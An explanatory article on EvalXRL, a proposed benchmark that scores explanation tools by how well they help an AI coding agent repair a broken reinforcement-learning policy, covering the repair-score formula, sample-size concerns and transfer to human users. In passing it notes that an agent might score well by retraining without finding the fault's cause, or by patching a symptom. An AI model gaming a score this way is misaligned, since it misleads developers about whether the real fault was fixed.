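In August 2026 Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that judges explanation tools by how well they help someone repair a broken policy. An AI coding agent receives the policy, its source code and one explanation tool. It can run experiments, use the tool repeatedly and retrain the policy before submitting a repair. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, then measures how well the repaired policy performs:

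repair score = (after − broken) / (sound − broken)

Suppose a broken cooling system scores 40 and a working one scores 100. If the repaired system scores 85, the repair score is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.75. In the benchmark, the agent also attempts the same repair without an explanation tool. If that attempt scores 0.5, the tool is credited only with the additional 0.25.

In another comparison, the agent receives a plain description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues expect some repairs to be inadequate even then, because fixing a fault can be harder than diagnosing it.

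The comparison without a tool will test their prediction that reporting a real symptom that isn't the cause can make a repair worse. For example, a cooling system may use too much electricity because its thermometer reads 5°C too high. If a tool correctly reports the high energy use, the agent might increase the energy penalty in the reward function instead of correcting the thermometer.

The ordinary repair score runs from 0 to 1, so a repair that makes the policy worse scores 0. Rachum and colleagues plan to measure harm using the score without those limits.

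They published the design before running the benchmark, with a minimum of six attempts for each combination of tool and fault. Six may be too few to test the prediction about harm. They list nine candidate faults and plan to start with three or four tools, for a total of up to 36 combinations. With six attempts, the smallest possible p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one of the tests they suggest, is 1/64, or about 0.016. Under their correction for multiple comparisons, a single harmful combination among 36 would need a p-value below about 0.0014, which takes at least ten attempts. They intend to set the final number after a pilot run.

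Unlike a replay of the original failure, the score measures the policy's performance on the whole task. But because the score is an average, a repair could get 0.98 and leave a rare, serious failure in place, so developers would still need to test held-out variants. An agent might also score well by retraining the policy without finding out what caused the failure.

Results from AI debuggers would be directly useful to anyone who has an AI agent do the debugging, but they are less certain to apply to people. Rachum and colleagues cite one study in which language models reached the same conclusions as people about explanations, and another that warns against substituting language models for human participants. They argue that a tool that doesn't help an AI agent is unlikely to help a person, because the agent reads the tool's output quite literally, but that one that does help the agent may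 still not help a person.

The first part of that argument is doubtful for recordings. People in the Ms. Pac-Man study learned much more from clips than from text or charts, but a coding agent that works mainly with text might get little from the same clips. People also get tired, forget earlier cases and can be swayed by a dramatic crash, so a remedy that directs their attention could help them but give an AI agent no new information.

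Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people with software experience and comparing their judgements with the agent's. They would test how well people understand the faults but not how well they repair them, since repairs would also depend on programming skill. The interviews could therefore show whether the same explanations inform people and AI agents, but not whether people would make better repairs.
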